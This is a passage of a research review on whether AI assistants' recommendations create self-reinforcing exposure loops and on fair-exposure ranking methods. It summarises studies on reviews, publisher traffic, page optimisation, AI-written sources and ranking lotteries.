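A product that an assistant leaves out today could still appear in tomorrow's answers. The disadvantage lasts only if one omission makes the next more likely. That would be a feedback loop, in which exposure now produces signals that make the assistant more likely to include the product later.

Early exposure could feed on itself through buyers, whose purchases and reviews give assistants more text to find. It could also do so through publishers, who may stop producing pages if readers no longer visit. Suppliers might rewrite their pages to suit assistants, and people might use assistants to write pages that assistants then cite. Researchers have measured parts of these routes, and simulations of a complete loop produce strong concentration. But in records of real answers, shares mostly stay stable or jump suddenly, with little sign of leaders steadily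 increasing their lead.

### Two identical products

A simple model shows how much luck could matter. Two equally good products start with one mention each. Each new mention goes to one of them at random, with probability proportional to the number of mentions it already has. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after the equivalent game of drawing a coloured ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour.

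The first new mention is a coin toss. If product A wins it, A has two of the three mentions and a two-thirds chance of getting the next. The chance that A wins both new mentions is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. B has the same chance of winning both, which leaves 1/3 for one each. After n new mentions, the chance that A has won exactly k of them is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × [k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!] = 1 / (n + 1)

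The first bracket counts the orders in which A could win k mentions, and the second is the probability of any one of those orders. Every value of k from 0 to n is equally likely, so A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Half the time, the winner ends with more than 75% of the mentions, even though the products are identical.

Luck matters much less once products have a history. If each starts with ten mentions, the winner's final share exceeds 75% only about 2% of the time. But a newcomer with one mention, facing an equally good rival with nine, ends with a 10% share on average and has about a 1 in 500 chance of finishing ahead.

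A better product can overcome an unlucky start, but slowly. Suppose products A and B start with one mention each, and because A is better, each of its mentions counts 5% more toward getting the next one. A will eventually get almost all the mentions, but after 10,000 mentions B would still be ahead about 40% of the time.

The long-run result changes if choice is not exactly proportional to past mentions. If A has a mentions and B has b, a more general rule is

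P(A gets the next mention) = a^γ / (a^γ + b^γ)

| How strongly choice follows past mentions | A's chance of the next mention if it has 60% so far | Long-run result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than proportionally (γ = 0.5) | 55% | Shares even out |
| Proportionally (γ = 1) | 60% | Shares settle at a random level |
| More than proportionally (γ = 2) | 69% | One product takes nearly everything |

Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, give a theoretical reason to expect the third case. They analyse the part of a recommender that weights the items in a user's history. An item's weight is proportional to how often it appears, multiplied by the exponential of a score learned in training. If A appears 60 times and B 40 times, and their scores are equal, A gets 60% of the weight. But training on unbalanced data also tends to raise the more frequent item's score. If A's score is 0.3 above B's,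 A's weight grows by a factor of 1.35 relative to B's, and its share rises to 67%.

The argument covers one component of a recommender and assumes that the rest of training doesn't undo the early advantage. It explains how more-than-proportional choice could arise but doesn't establish that commercial assistants choose this way.

### From one mention to the next

In the loop through buyers, an assistant names a shoe, some users buy it, and a few of them review it. The assistant then finds those reviews in a search or learns from them in training.

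There is good evidence that reviews affect choice. In Chu and Hou's tests, an invented brand with twice as many reviews as a famous one won 80% of trials when the products were otherwise identical. It would have won 67% if the models had chosen in proportion to review counts. Review counts probably matter less when products also differ in price and features.

What a model learned in training also seems to matter. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reports that, of 40 ChatGPT answers that cited no sources, one company appeared in 30, another in 28, and a rival in none. This is consistent with the model having recalled the first two from training, but the answers came from only four questions, each asked ten times, and the data can't prove where the names came from.

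The links from a mention to sales, and from sales to new text, are harder to establish. The mention has to cause purchases that would not otherwise have happened, and those purchases have to produce enough text to change a later answer. If one buyer in 50 leaves a review, a shoe with 5,000 reviews needs 250,000 more sales to double that number, while a shoe with 50 reviews needs 2,500. Any such loop should therefore be strongest for new products.

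Rienecker and colleagues warn that AI recommendations can reinforce themselves as their results enter training data, but their audit didn't test this. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) found that a news recommender could produce headlines that seemed to suit the reader but were memorised popular ones. If those headlines entered later training data, already popular headlines would get more exposure. The experiment didn't show this happening in a deployed product.

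### A loop among simulated shoppers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated the complete feedback loop between a recommender and its users. A language model played about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys, each based on a real Amazon customer's history. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed every shopper five products, the shopper picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the new choices.

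Exposure became more unequal with all four recommenders tested. Two were conventional recommenders, which score each product as a unit, and two were generative ones, which write out a product's code piece by piece.

| Recommender, toys | Gini in first cycle | Gini in last cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.933 | 0.970 |
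| OneRec (generative) | 0.903 | 0.916 |

For office products, all four ended between 0.966 and 0.993, but the generative recommenders kept different shoppers' lists more distinct. In the last office-products cycle, the average overlap between two shoppers' lists (Jaccard similarity) was 0.06 for OneRec and 0.22 for SASRec.

TIGER's range of office products narrowed more when its product codes came from purchasing patterns than when they came from product descriptions. Yang and colleagues suggest that purchase data carry existing popularity into the codes. But the pattern partly reversed for OneRec with toys.

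The shoppers had to pick one of the five products on every turn, and they couldn't hear about others from a friend or an advertisement. So every recommendation was certain to produce data favouring a product the system had already shown. Real shoppers can ignore a list, which should weaken the feedback loop.

### When readers stop visiting

An assistant could also reduce the number of sources it has to choose from by sending them fewer visitors. Agarwal and Sen's trial measured the first step in this process and showed that AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside sites. If fewer visits mean less income, some publishers will produce less or close. A general fall in traffic could increase concentration even if every site lost the same percentage, because publishers with thin margins would close first.

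*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), which estimates the effect of AI Overviews on Wikipedia's search traffic, describes this as a potential feedback loop. It adds that the supply of content could suffer even when a publisher doesn't earn money directly from visits. Wikipedia, for example, needs some readers to become editors. The study measures traffic, so the effect on what people write remains a conjecture.

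Being mentioned may bring a publisher readers even without a click. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, lost total traffic. AI products sent publishers so few visitors at the time that lost referrals probably don't explain the drop. The paper suggests that fewer mentions made people less aware of these publishers, so fewer people later visited their sites directly.

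If so, a publisher that disappears from AI answers could lose readers elsewhere too, and with them some of the money it needs to produce pages worth citing. But the study had no data on the mentions, and its main comparison ends six weeks after blocking, too soon to show whether a publisher's output shrinks.

### Rewriting pages for assistants

Suppliers try to gain exposure through generative engine optimisation (GEO), changing pages so that assistants are more likely to cite or recommend them. Exposure could then lead to more exposure if successful suppliers spend their extra income on further optimisation.

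*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested rewriting on pages that ChatGPT had found but not cited. Over 160 queries, ChatGPT cited the rewritten pages 48% of the time and the originals 39%. If each query tested one page, the gap could be due to chance. The researchers told ChatGPT to fetch the pages, so the test doesn't show whether rewriting helps a page get found.

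Common advice about page design may do little to increase citations. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that page properties, such as question-and-answer blocks and summary boxes, explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same website. Citation counts were highly repeatable, so the remaining variation was not just noise. The counts seemed to follow the assistant's own search ranking, which a supplier can't easily see.

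A company's own pages are also a small share of the sources assistants cite about it. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, classified about 150,000 citations from answers that mentioned brands tracked by Kumar's company, Ranqo. Of these, 2.9% led to the brand's own site and 75% to other companies' sites. "Best of" lists made up 21% of all citations, so a place on one widely used list may do more for a brand than rewriting its home page. Such lists could reinforce early exposure if their writers pick brands that assistants already recommend.

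Measuring the benefit is difficult because use of AI assistants is growing. If visits from ChatGPT double after a company rewrites its site, they might have doubled anyway. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) compares rewritten pages with other pages on the same site. This accounts for growth that affects the whole site, but the company chose which pages to rewrite, so differences between the pages could still bias the result.

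Copying slows this loop. If suppliers compete for a fixed number of citations, one can gain only at another's expense. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the research, cites evidence that the gains can shrink as more suppliers adopt the same tactic, as Chu and Hou found when all nine invented brands made a clinical claim. The survey recommends testing each tactic on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of documents, because a trial with one rewritten page can't show what happens when every supplier uses the tactic.

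### Pages that AI wrote

People now publish large amounts of AI-written text, and assistants cite some of it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through the assistants' ordinary websites. They collected the text of 19,154 cited pages, and Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged about 16% of them. The share was highest for Copilot (27.8%), followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%).

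The true shares may be higher. In a test on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text, Pangram missed 31%. If it missed the same proportion here, about 23% of the cited pages were AI-written. ChatGPT's 7.3% also appears to be a share of all its pages, including those whose text the researchers couldn't collect. Excluding those pages would raise the figure to about 10%, if the researchers collected the same proportion of ChatGPT's pages as of the whole sample.

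Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found a much higher figure for ChatGPT, classifying 38.9% of its references as AI-written or mixed in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Much of the gap between the two studies may come from the questions, because Druck and Smith mostly asked for comparisons of products, businesses and places. The June figure was 27.5% for their more general questions. They also used a different detector, GPTZero, so neither study gives a reliable figure for all of ChatGPT's sources.

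Citing AI-written pages doesn't by itself create a feedback loop. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, 97% of the pages flagged as AI-written came from sites outside the 25 most cited, so these pages may even spread citations among more sites. But users could still see a narrower range of products and opinions if many sites published the same AI-written recommendations.

Druck and Smith, who work for a marketing firm, simulated that possibility. For each question, they started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. The simulation then repeated four steps:

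1. A model answered the question ten times from the available pages.
2. The model expanded one of its answers into an article.
3. The researchers added the article to the collection.
4. A search tool chose the passages for the next round of answers.

The researchers called a question "collapsed" when all ten answers named the same items or, for general questions, said essentially the same thing. In the largest test, with 742 questions comparing products, people or places, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% to 74% within 30 rounds. Of 1,528 simulations, including some in which the new articles replaced the original pages, 80% ended in collapse. Collapse didn't occur when the researchers added no articles.

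Many of the winners won by luck, as in the urn model. Nine simulations of a question about the best Twitch streamers each ended with a different set of names. Items that few answers initially mentioned usually disappeared, but 7% to 10% of the items that every answer initially mentioned also disappeared.

The model's preference for its own articles drove the process. In one version of the simulation, it cited 39% of them, compared with 9% of other AI-written pages and 7% of human-written ones. Its own articles were more direct and better organised, but that explained only part of the preference. Among pages that a model gave full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was 38% for these articles and 13% for the original pages.

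The simulated loop probably ran faster than any real one would, because the simulation added no new human-written pages. It also depended on articles that restated the model's own answer to the same question. In one test, about 40% of the original pages were already AI-written, but only 3% of the questions were collapsed at the start, so the share of AI-written pages is a poor measure of the danger. A journalist who asks ChatGPT for the ten best films and then writes about them could contribute to the loop without triggering an AI detector.

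*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes how AI-written pages can first crowd out other sources in search results, after which poor or deliberately harmful pages get through more easily. In the paper's tests, an older keyword-based search method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers based on language models blocked more of it.

### Do shares harden over months?

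If there were a strong feedback loop, brands that assistants already name often should appear more and more, while the rest fade. In *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, Żatuchin (2026) tracked 12 software brands over 52 days. He asked Gemini 3.1 Pro nine questions in three languages, each for buyers in two countries, which made 54 versions. He checked whether the answers to each version named each of four particular brands, giving 216 combinations of brand and question version.

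In most cases, Gemini named a brand in all three of its answers to a question or in none. Between 94.5% and 97.5% of these consistent results were unchanged at the next check, and none reversed completely. Gemini named the tracked brands 247 times in the first round and 246 times in the last. The number of brand and question combinations in which the three answers disagreed rose slightly, from 14 to 19, though it should have fallen if Gemini's choices were becoming more fixed.

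But the loop had little chance to operate in this test. The model version stayed the same, so the model couldn't learn from new text through training, and it searched the web in only 4 of the last 162 answers. When Żatuchin told Gemini to search, it did so in 100 of 162 answers, and those 100 were harder to predict from earlier results than the other 62.

Kumar's data, from March to May 2026, cover more brands and several assistants that did search. Visibility was flat on Gemini, Claude and Grok and fell slightly on the other two, by about 1.3% per round of questions on ChatGPT and 0.8% on Perplexity. Changes in the questions may explain part of that decline. When Kumar grouped the brands by how well known they were, almost no group showed a clear trend. Famous brands appeared far more often than small ones from the first round (73% of answers against 11%), but that gap reflects years of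 earlier exposure, quality or both.

Żatuchin's earlier audit covers a longer period. It found no rise in overall concentration over seven months, although individual brands could have changed places.

None of this rules out a loop. In the urn model with proportional choice, shares barely move once each product has thousands of mentions, because one more mention makes almost no difference. Established brands would therefore have stable shares with or without a loop. The stable results are better evidence against the version in which one product ends up with nearly all the mentions, but even that shift could be too slow to detect in seven months.

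### Changes that reshuffle exposure

The company running an assistant can change who gets exposure much faster than sales or reviews could. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) found that ChatGPT cited Reddit in almost 60% of answers in early August 2025 and around 10% by mid-September. Wikipedia's share fell from roughly 55% to under 20%. Google's AI Mode and Perplexity had no similar drop, which suggests the cause was specific to ChatGPT. A Semrush manager thinks OpenAI wanted to avoid relying too heavily on certain sites.

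ChatGPT's citations of Reddit may have fallen again a year later. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports data from the tracking firm Promptwatch showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations dropped from 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026. Promptwatch warns that a fault in its data collection could be responsible. These percentages aren't comparable with Semrush's, because Promptwatch counted citations while Semrush counted answers.

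Other kinds of source have gained and lost exposure too:

- According to Axios' *LinkedIn is becoming a top source for AI chatbots* (2026), the frequency with which chatbots cited LinkedIn doubled between November 2025 and March 2026.
- Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that ChatGPT's citations of pages with "best" or "top" in their addresses fell by 30% between December 2025 and January 2026.
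- MediaPost reports an analysis in which the top three sites' share of ChatGPT citations rose by 53% in one month, to 22%.

The last example shows that a sudden change can also increase concentration. These figures come from marketing and tracking firms, which benefit when clients worry about such changes, but the shifts are too large and abrupt to look like a slow build-up of reviews. New models can have a similar effect. For example, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed which products the model bought most often in the mock store.

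Competing assistants also limit the feedback loop if they don't all learn from the same signals. Kumar followed one company, ParallelDots, for five weeks. Its mention rate rose from 37% to 62% on Perplexity and fell from 45% to 20% on ChatGPT. A loop across the whole market would tend to move both rates in the same direction, though one company is too small a sample to establish a general pattern.

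A search at answer time can bring in suppliers that a model has never learned about, but it often doesn't. Jack, Lehman and colleagues made about 37,000 runs of shopping and business questions, mostly with GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, 2026). About half of the specialist and regional brands on their list never appeared in the search results or the answers. When specialist brands did appear, GPT-5.4 mini recommended them slightly more often than it recommended category leaders, so their main problem was getting found.

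Of the specialist brands that appeared at all, 60% did so only when the researchers replaced the assistant's built-in search with one of two outside tools, Exa or Brave. Some of that gain may come from running more searches, but the result still suggests that a small brand can be absent because one search system leaves it out, even if the model has no lasting bias against it.

### Data that would confirm or refute a loop

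A company that runs an assistant could test this most clearly with an experiment. It could take 1,000 pairs of nearly equal products and, for three months, name a randomly chosen product from each pair in 60% of answers and the other in 40%. The assistant would then go back to choosing normally. If the 20-point gap had vanished six months later, the extra exposure would have had no lasting effect. A remaining gap of 10 points would show a feedback loop that fades, and a gap above 20 points would show that early leads grow. The company could use records of sales, reviews and new web pages to identify which links in the loop were responsible.

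Outsiders can't assign mentions at random, but they could follow new products from launch, when the urn model predicts that luck matters most. They would ask an assistant the same questions every week, with web search on and off. Answers without search should change mainly when the assistant's developer releases a new model, so a jump in mentions at that point would suggest that the training data had changed the product's exposure. If products with similar prices and laboratory results started with similar numbers of mentions and then diverged, that would support a feedback loop, while early gaps that closed would count against one.

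Researchers could also estimate the power γ directly. In the formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted to shopping agents' choices, the coefficient on the logarithm of the number of reviews is a power of this kind, because exp(c × ln n) equals n^c. If new reviews rose in proportion to sales, a value above 1 would suggest that one product would end up with nearly all the sales, while a value below 1 would suggest that shares would even out.

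Traffic records could show whether an assistant's mention of a site leads people to visit it later. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses people's browsing histories to study visits from ChatGPT and changes in their use of ordinary search. To test whether lost visits shrink the supply of sources, researchers would need data on publishers rather than readers, such as how many original articles each publisher produced before and after AI summaries reached its country or language.

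Researchers could save an assistant's answers and check whether pages published later repeat the same recommendations in the same order. They could then see whether the assistant cites those pages and stops recommending items the pages leave out. This method would detect copied recommendations whether a person or a model wrote the page.

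## Can exposure be spread without making answers worse?

An assistant can spread exposure among nearly equal options with almost no loss in answer quality, but rotating through all the options makes answers much worse when a few are clearly better than the rest.

The assistant could rotate the five shoes with relevance scores from 0.80 to 0.76, naming A and B in one answer, B and C in the next, then C and D, D and E, and finally E and A. In every five answers, each shoe comes first once and second once, so each gets a 20% share and the HHI across answers falls from about 5,260 to 2,000. Average relevance, with second place weighted at 0.63 of first, falls by 2%, from about 0.796 to 0.780. If the scores were 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, the same rotation would reduce average relevance by about a third.

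| What the assistant does | Average relevance, near-equal shoes | Average relevance, unequal shoes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always names A, then B | 0.796 | 0.931 |
| Names A and B, swapping their order half the time | 0.795 | 0.925 |
| Makes exposure proportional to relevance | 0.780 | 0.725 |
| Rotates all five | 0.780 | 0.610 |

When the shoes are nearly equally good, the assistant's choice of rule hardly matters. When they are unequal, proportional exposure lowers answer quality by 22% and full rotation lowers it by 34%, but sharing exposure between the two good shoes lowers it by only 0.6%. Researchers have developed several ways to automatically find changes like this, which spread exposure with little loss of quality.

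### A lottery over rankings

Singh and Joachims choose the probability P(i, j) that each item i appears in each position j. They look for the probabilities that maximise usefulness to the user:

U = Σ u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j), summed over all items and positions

As before, u(i) stands for relevance and v(j) for attention. Each item's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must each position's. The operator then adds a fairness rule, such as equal average exposure for two groups. Exposure is a sum of the unknown probabilities multiplied by fixed weights, so the problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Five shoes give 25 unknowns, whereas working with whole rankings would require a probability for each of the 120 possible orders.

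The solution is a table of probabilities, and the assistant still has to show one actual ranking. Suppose the program returns this table for three products:

| Product | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Drawing each position separately could put A in two places at once. Instead, a procedure called Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition turns the table into a lottery over complete rankings:

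1. Pick a ranking that the table allows, such as A, B, C.
2. Give it the smallest of its three probabilities (50%, 20% and 50%), which is 20%.
3. Subtract that 20% from the three cells it used.
4. Repeat until nothing is left.

The lottery here picks the ranking ABC with a 20% chance, BCA with 20%, ACB with 30% and BAC with 30%. Adding these up reproduces every cell of the table. A lottery over n items requires at most (n − 1)² + 1 rankings, or 17 for five shoes.

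In Singh and Joachims's example with six job applicants, choosing at random between just two rankings was enough to give men and women equal exposure. This lowered the usefulness of the list from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. If the women's scores were near zero, the same random choice would lower usefulness by about 21%. In a test on news articles, making exposure proportional to relevance lowered usefulness very little, because exposure in the ordinary ranking was already close to proportional.

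Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a person who repeats a question gets the same ranking. This makes a service feel more reliable. It also means that someone who drew shoes A and B would never discover the other three by asking again.

### A running account of attention owed

A lottery is fair on average, but by chance a supplier can still go a long time with little attention. Biega and colleagues avoid this by tracking the attention each supplier has received and favouring, in each new ranking, those whose total falls furthest short of their relevance.

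The account for the five shoes would begin like this, with ties going to the more relevant shoe. Each number is the attention a shoe has received minus the attention it was owed.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: A, then B | +0.41 | +0.18 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| 2: C, then D | +0.20 | −0.02 | +0.21 | −0.01 | −0.39 |
| 3: E, then B | 0.00 | +0.17 | +0.01 | −0.21 | +0.03 |

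The absolute values of the gaps add up to 1.18 after the first answer and 0.42 after the third. If all three answers had named A and B, the total after the third would have been 3.55.

To choose each ranking, Biega and colleagues solve an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. X(i, j) is 1 if supplier i takes position j and 0 if it doesn't. The program minimises

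Σ |A(i) + v(j) − R(i) − r(i)| × X(i, j)

A(i) and R(i) are the accumulated totals, as before, and r(i) is the supplier's relevance to the current question. The program must also keep the ranking's quality to at least a fraction θ of the best possible ranking's quality. The quality measure is NDCG, a standard score that gives more weight to relevance near the top of a list.

With θ at 0.95, all three answers in the table are acceptable, since the third is only about 3% less useful than naming A and B. With the unequal shoes, the program could swap A and B but could never name C, because an answer with A and C is only 83% as useful as the best one. The floor protects users from that worse answer, but C's shortfall keeps growing.

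Biega and colleagues simulated 100 suppliers, with only the top place getting attention. When all were equally relevant, each took one turn at the top in every 100 rankings, and unfairness returned to zero without any loss of ranking quality. When relevance fell linearly down the list, the method was fairer than sorting by relevance only if the floor on ranking quality was below 80%. When relevance fell exponentially, even a 50% floor allowed no change to the ranking.

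They then used guest ratings of Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, repeating one ranking 20,000 times for each city. Most listings had similar ratings, so rotation worked well. Without a quality floor, unfairness fell almost to zero each time all the listings had taken a turn. With a floor, quality often fell less than the floor allowed. But Boston had 3,944 listings, so a full round would take about 13 months if people asked the question ten times a day.

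The integer program is also hard to scale, because the number of unknowns is the square of the number of suppliers. The researchers therefore gave it only 100 candidates at a time, a mix of the most relevant suppliers and those owed the most attention. Sometimes none of the suppliers owed attention could reach the top without violating the floor, and the method went back to sorting by relevance for long stretches.

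### Controllers

A controller is simpler because it doesn't solve an optimisation problem for every answer. It raises each item's relevance score by a bonus that grows with the item's shortfall in exposure, then sorts the items by the total. FairCo, a well-known controller, calculates the bonus from how far an item's group has fallen behind the best-treated group.

In a basic version for individual items, the score could be

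relevance + 0.2 × shortfall

After one answer naming A and B, shoe C has a shortfall of 0.20, which raises its score from 0.78 to 0.82. D rises to about 0.81, while A stays at 0.80 because it has no shortfall. The next answer therefore names C and D, the same result as with the integer program.

The two methods differ when the shoes are unequal. C starts at 0.50, and its shortfall grows by about 0.16 with every answer that omits it. After 13 such answers its score passes B's 0.90, and the controller names it despite its low relevance. A smaller multiplier would delay this but not prevent it, so an operator wanting to protect users would still need a floor.

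### A dial for randomness

Kim and Diaz use Plackett–Luce sampling, which builds a ranking by drawing one item at a time. The system draws the first item with odds that depend on its score, removes it, draws the second from those that remain, and so on. At each step, an item's chance is

exp(s^α) / Σ exp(s^α), with the sum over the items not yet drawn

The score s is the retriever's score, rescaled so that the lowest in the collection is 1 and the highest is 2. The number α controls fairness. When α is zero, every item has the same chance. As α rises, the odds increasingly favour items with high scores, until the same ranking comes up almost every time.

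If the five near-equal shoes were the whole collection, each would appear in the following share of two-shoe answers:

| α | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 48% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| 2 | 88% | 60% | 29% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 99% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The rescaling always gives the worst item 1 and the best item 2, so the size of the gap between them has no effect. With α at 1, shoe E would appear in 25% of answers whether it suited 30% of people or 76%. A real collection contains plenty of irrelevant documents, which would set the bottom of the scale and bring the scores of near-equal shoes closer together. But if an operator applied the formula to a short list of finalists, each item's odds of appearing would have little to do with its merit.

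### Do assistants already run a lottery?

Assistants' answers already vary when someone repeats a question, partly because a language model chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones. The probabilities have the same mathematical form as in Plackett–Luce sampling, with each word's score divided by a setting called temperature. This variation might spread exposure without any further work.

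A language model's scores reflect which words are likely to come next, given its training and the text in front of it, so a famous brand can score higher than an equally good unknown one. If a model had a 90% chance of writing the famous name and a 10% chance of writing the unknown one, exposure over thousands of answers would split about 90 to 10, even though the products are equally good. Nothing keeps track of the exposure the unknown brand has missed, so later answers don't make up for it.

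Raising the temperature would narrow the gap. Doubling it from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results, which turns a 90-10 split into 75-25. But it would also make the model more likely to choose unlikely words in the rest of the answer, including in prices and other facts. Raising the temperature also wouldn't help a brand that the model neither found in its search nor learned about in training.

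A better design would make the random selection outside the language model. Ordinary software could draw two products from those that meet a minimum quality standard, and the model could then write about them. The operator would know the exact odds and could show them to an auditor.

### Tests with retrieval-augmented generation

Kim and Diaz tested whether randomizing the retriever's rankings makes written answers worse. They combined three retrievers with four language models from the Flan family to make 12 RAG systems, and ran them on seven tasks. For each request, they drew 100 rankings, gave the top five documents from each to the model, and scored the results. They turned off random word choice in the language models, so any variation came from the retriever.

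The scale for how unequal the documents' exposure was runs from 0, for a uniformly random ranking, to 1, for a ranking that never changes. In a text-generation task based on news articles, the results for the strongest of the 12 systems were typical. It scored 0.449 with a fixed ranking. Compared with that, its score was 0.02 higher with slight randomness (0.8 to 1 on the scale), 0.01 lower with moderate randomness (0.4 to 0.6) and 0.15 lower when the ranking was almost completely random (below 0.2).

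Ten of the 12 systems scored higher on this task with slight randomness than with a fixed ranking, and two scored the same, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. On a classification task with academic papers, six systems scored higher, two the same and four lower. These results are better evidence that a little randomness does no obvious harm than that it helps. Kim and Diaz suggest that randomness might help by removing a distracting document that a fixed ranking always includes, or by adding a useful one that it always misses.

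This result may not apply to commercial assistants. The models were small and old by 2026 standards. About 31% of the available documents in the news task were useful, far more than in a typical web search, so even a random draw often included something good. The comparison also groups requests by how unequal their exposure turned out to be, so different groups can contain different mixes of easy and hard requests, which could explain some of the small gains.

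Kim and Diaz estimated which documents an answer drew on by having another model check whether each retrieved document supported the answer. By this measure, spreading exposure more evenly in retrieval generally spread it more evenly in answers too. But the answers drew on a smaller share of the retrieved documents, because more of those documents were unhelpful. When most were unhelpful, the language model relied on a few good ones, and exposure could be more unequal in the answer than in retrieval. The check is imperfect, since a document can support a statement that the model would have written without it. Even so, an operator that published only its retrieval statistics could overstate how evenly it treats publishers.

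Retrieval can also affect how well an assistant answers questions about obscure subjects. In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) had two language models write short encyclopedia articles from their titles, with and without ten retrieved documents. They scored each article by its overlap with the real one and compared scores across subjects of different popularity. For geography articles, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring popularity groups was 8.3 points when Google's Gemma model worked alone and 16.8 to 20.8 points with retrieval, depending on the retriever.

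Retrieval raised average scores, so a gap may have widened because some groups gained more than others, without anyone getting a worse article. Gemma's gap also more than doubled when Dehghan and McDonald grouped geography articles alphabetically, which should have nothing to do with fairness. With only 144 geography questions divided among four groups, some of the widening is probably noise. When the models wrote titles for articles instead, retrieval narrowed 18 of the 24 gaps for geography. Sharing exposure among sources and serving all questions equally well are separate goals, and an operator has to measure both.

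### Newer methods for recommenders

*Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TriRec, a recommender in which a language model writes a short pitch for each product, tailored to the user. The model then reads the pitches and scores the products. A separate program reorders the list one position at a time, accounting for how much exposure each product has already had. It gives relevance the most weight at the top of the list and fairness more weight further down.

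The tests used 2,000 users in each of four datasets. On CDs and vinyl, including fairness in the reordering reduced the exposure gap between more and less popular products from 0.168 to 0.159. Ranking quality rose from 0.487 to 0.499, though a difference that small could easily be chance. Giving fairness a fixed weight at every position in the list reduced the gap to 0.130, but quality fell to 0.464, about 7% below 0.499. As with the shoes, the gap could be reduced slightly with little or no loss of quality, but reducing it further made the rankings worse.

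TriRec measures fairness by comparing each popularity group's exposure with the share it had in past data, so a perfect score would reproduce the old distribution. That could stop a recommender from making popular products even more dominant, but it wouldn't correct an unfair starting point.

The pitches helped products with no earlier exposure more than they helped others. In a test with 50 candidates per user, they raised these products' share of top places by 43.6% compared with a version without pitches. An operator would have to prevent exaggeration in the pitches. When Gong and colleagues limited them to facts in the product catalogue, strong exaggeration fell to between 0.5% and 2% of pitches, and about 90% of the gain in accuracy remained.

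Another approach has a language model choose the fairness rule. *FAIRGate* (Jain, Ayiku and Fletcher, 2026) gave a small Llama model five options for each film list, such as adding less popular films, limiting any one group's share, or leaving the list alone. Ordinary software made the change and rejected it if the list lost too much relevance. For 1,000 users, coverage of less popular films rose by 21.5% with no loss of ranking quality. But ranking quality was only 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the original lists had very little accuracy to lose. Applying the rules in a fixed order, without a language model, gave slightly better ranking quality and a more even split between genres, but added fewer less popular films.

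Studies of systems that aim for equal exposure across all suppliers have reported larger losses in quality. In *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, Li and Hong (2026) trained a small add-on that adjusts an existing recommender's scores. The recommender in their tests was not a language model.

| Products | Gini coefficient across suppliers | Loss of ranking quality |
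| --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty products | 0.73 to 0.63 | 6% |
| Films and television | 0.77 to 0.64 | 6% |
| Beers | 0.94 to 0.85 | 13% |

Li and Hong describe the 13% loss of accuracy as negligible. That is hard to accept, although most of the rival methods they tested lost more. Exposure among brewers was still extremely unequal after the adjustment.

Some methods that researchers call fair don't spread exposure. *FAIDER* (Wu and He, 2026) keeps a language model's recommendations similar when a user's stated gender changes but their viewing history doesn't. On film data, this cut the difference between the resulting lists by 36% with one model and 65% with another, and ranking quality fell by at most 3%. A recommender that showed everyone the same two films would pass this test perfectly but give every other film no exposure.

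Balancing viewpoints can require treating sources unequally. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, predict the lean of a model's answers by adding the model's own lean to the lean of each retrieved document, weighted by position. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the first document and 0.3 for the second, each source leans left or right by 1, and the model leans right by 0.1 without any documents. If left-leaning and right-leaning sources shared both positions equally, the answers would still lean right by 0.1. The system could cancel this by putting a left-leaning source first 60% of the time and keeping the second position evenly split, but right-leaning publishers would then get first place less often for reasons unrelated to their work.

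This formula predicted the lean of new answers well in 17 of 24 settings. Zhao and colleagues used questions with two equally plausible answers, for which an even split is a sensible target, but it would be a bad one for a question that has a right answer.

### What is harder in an assistant

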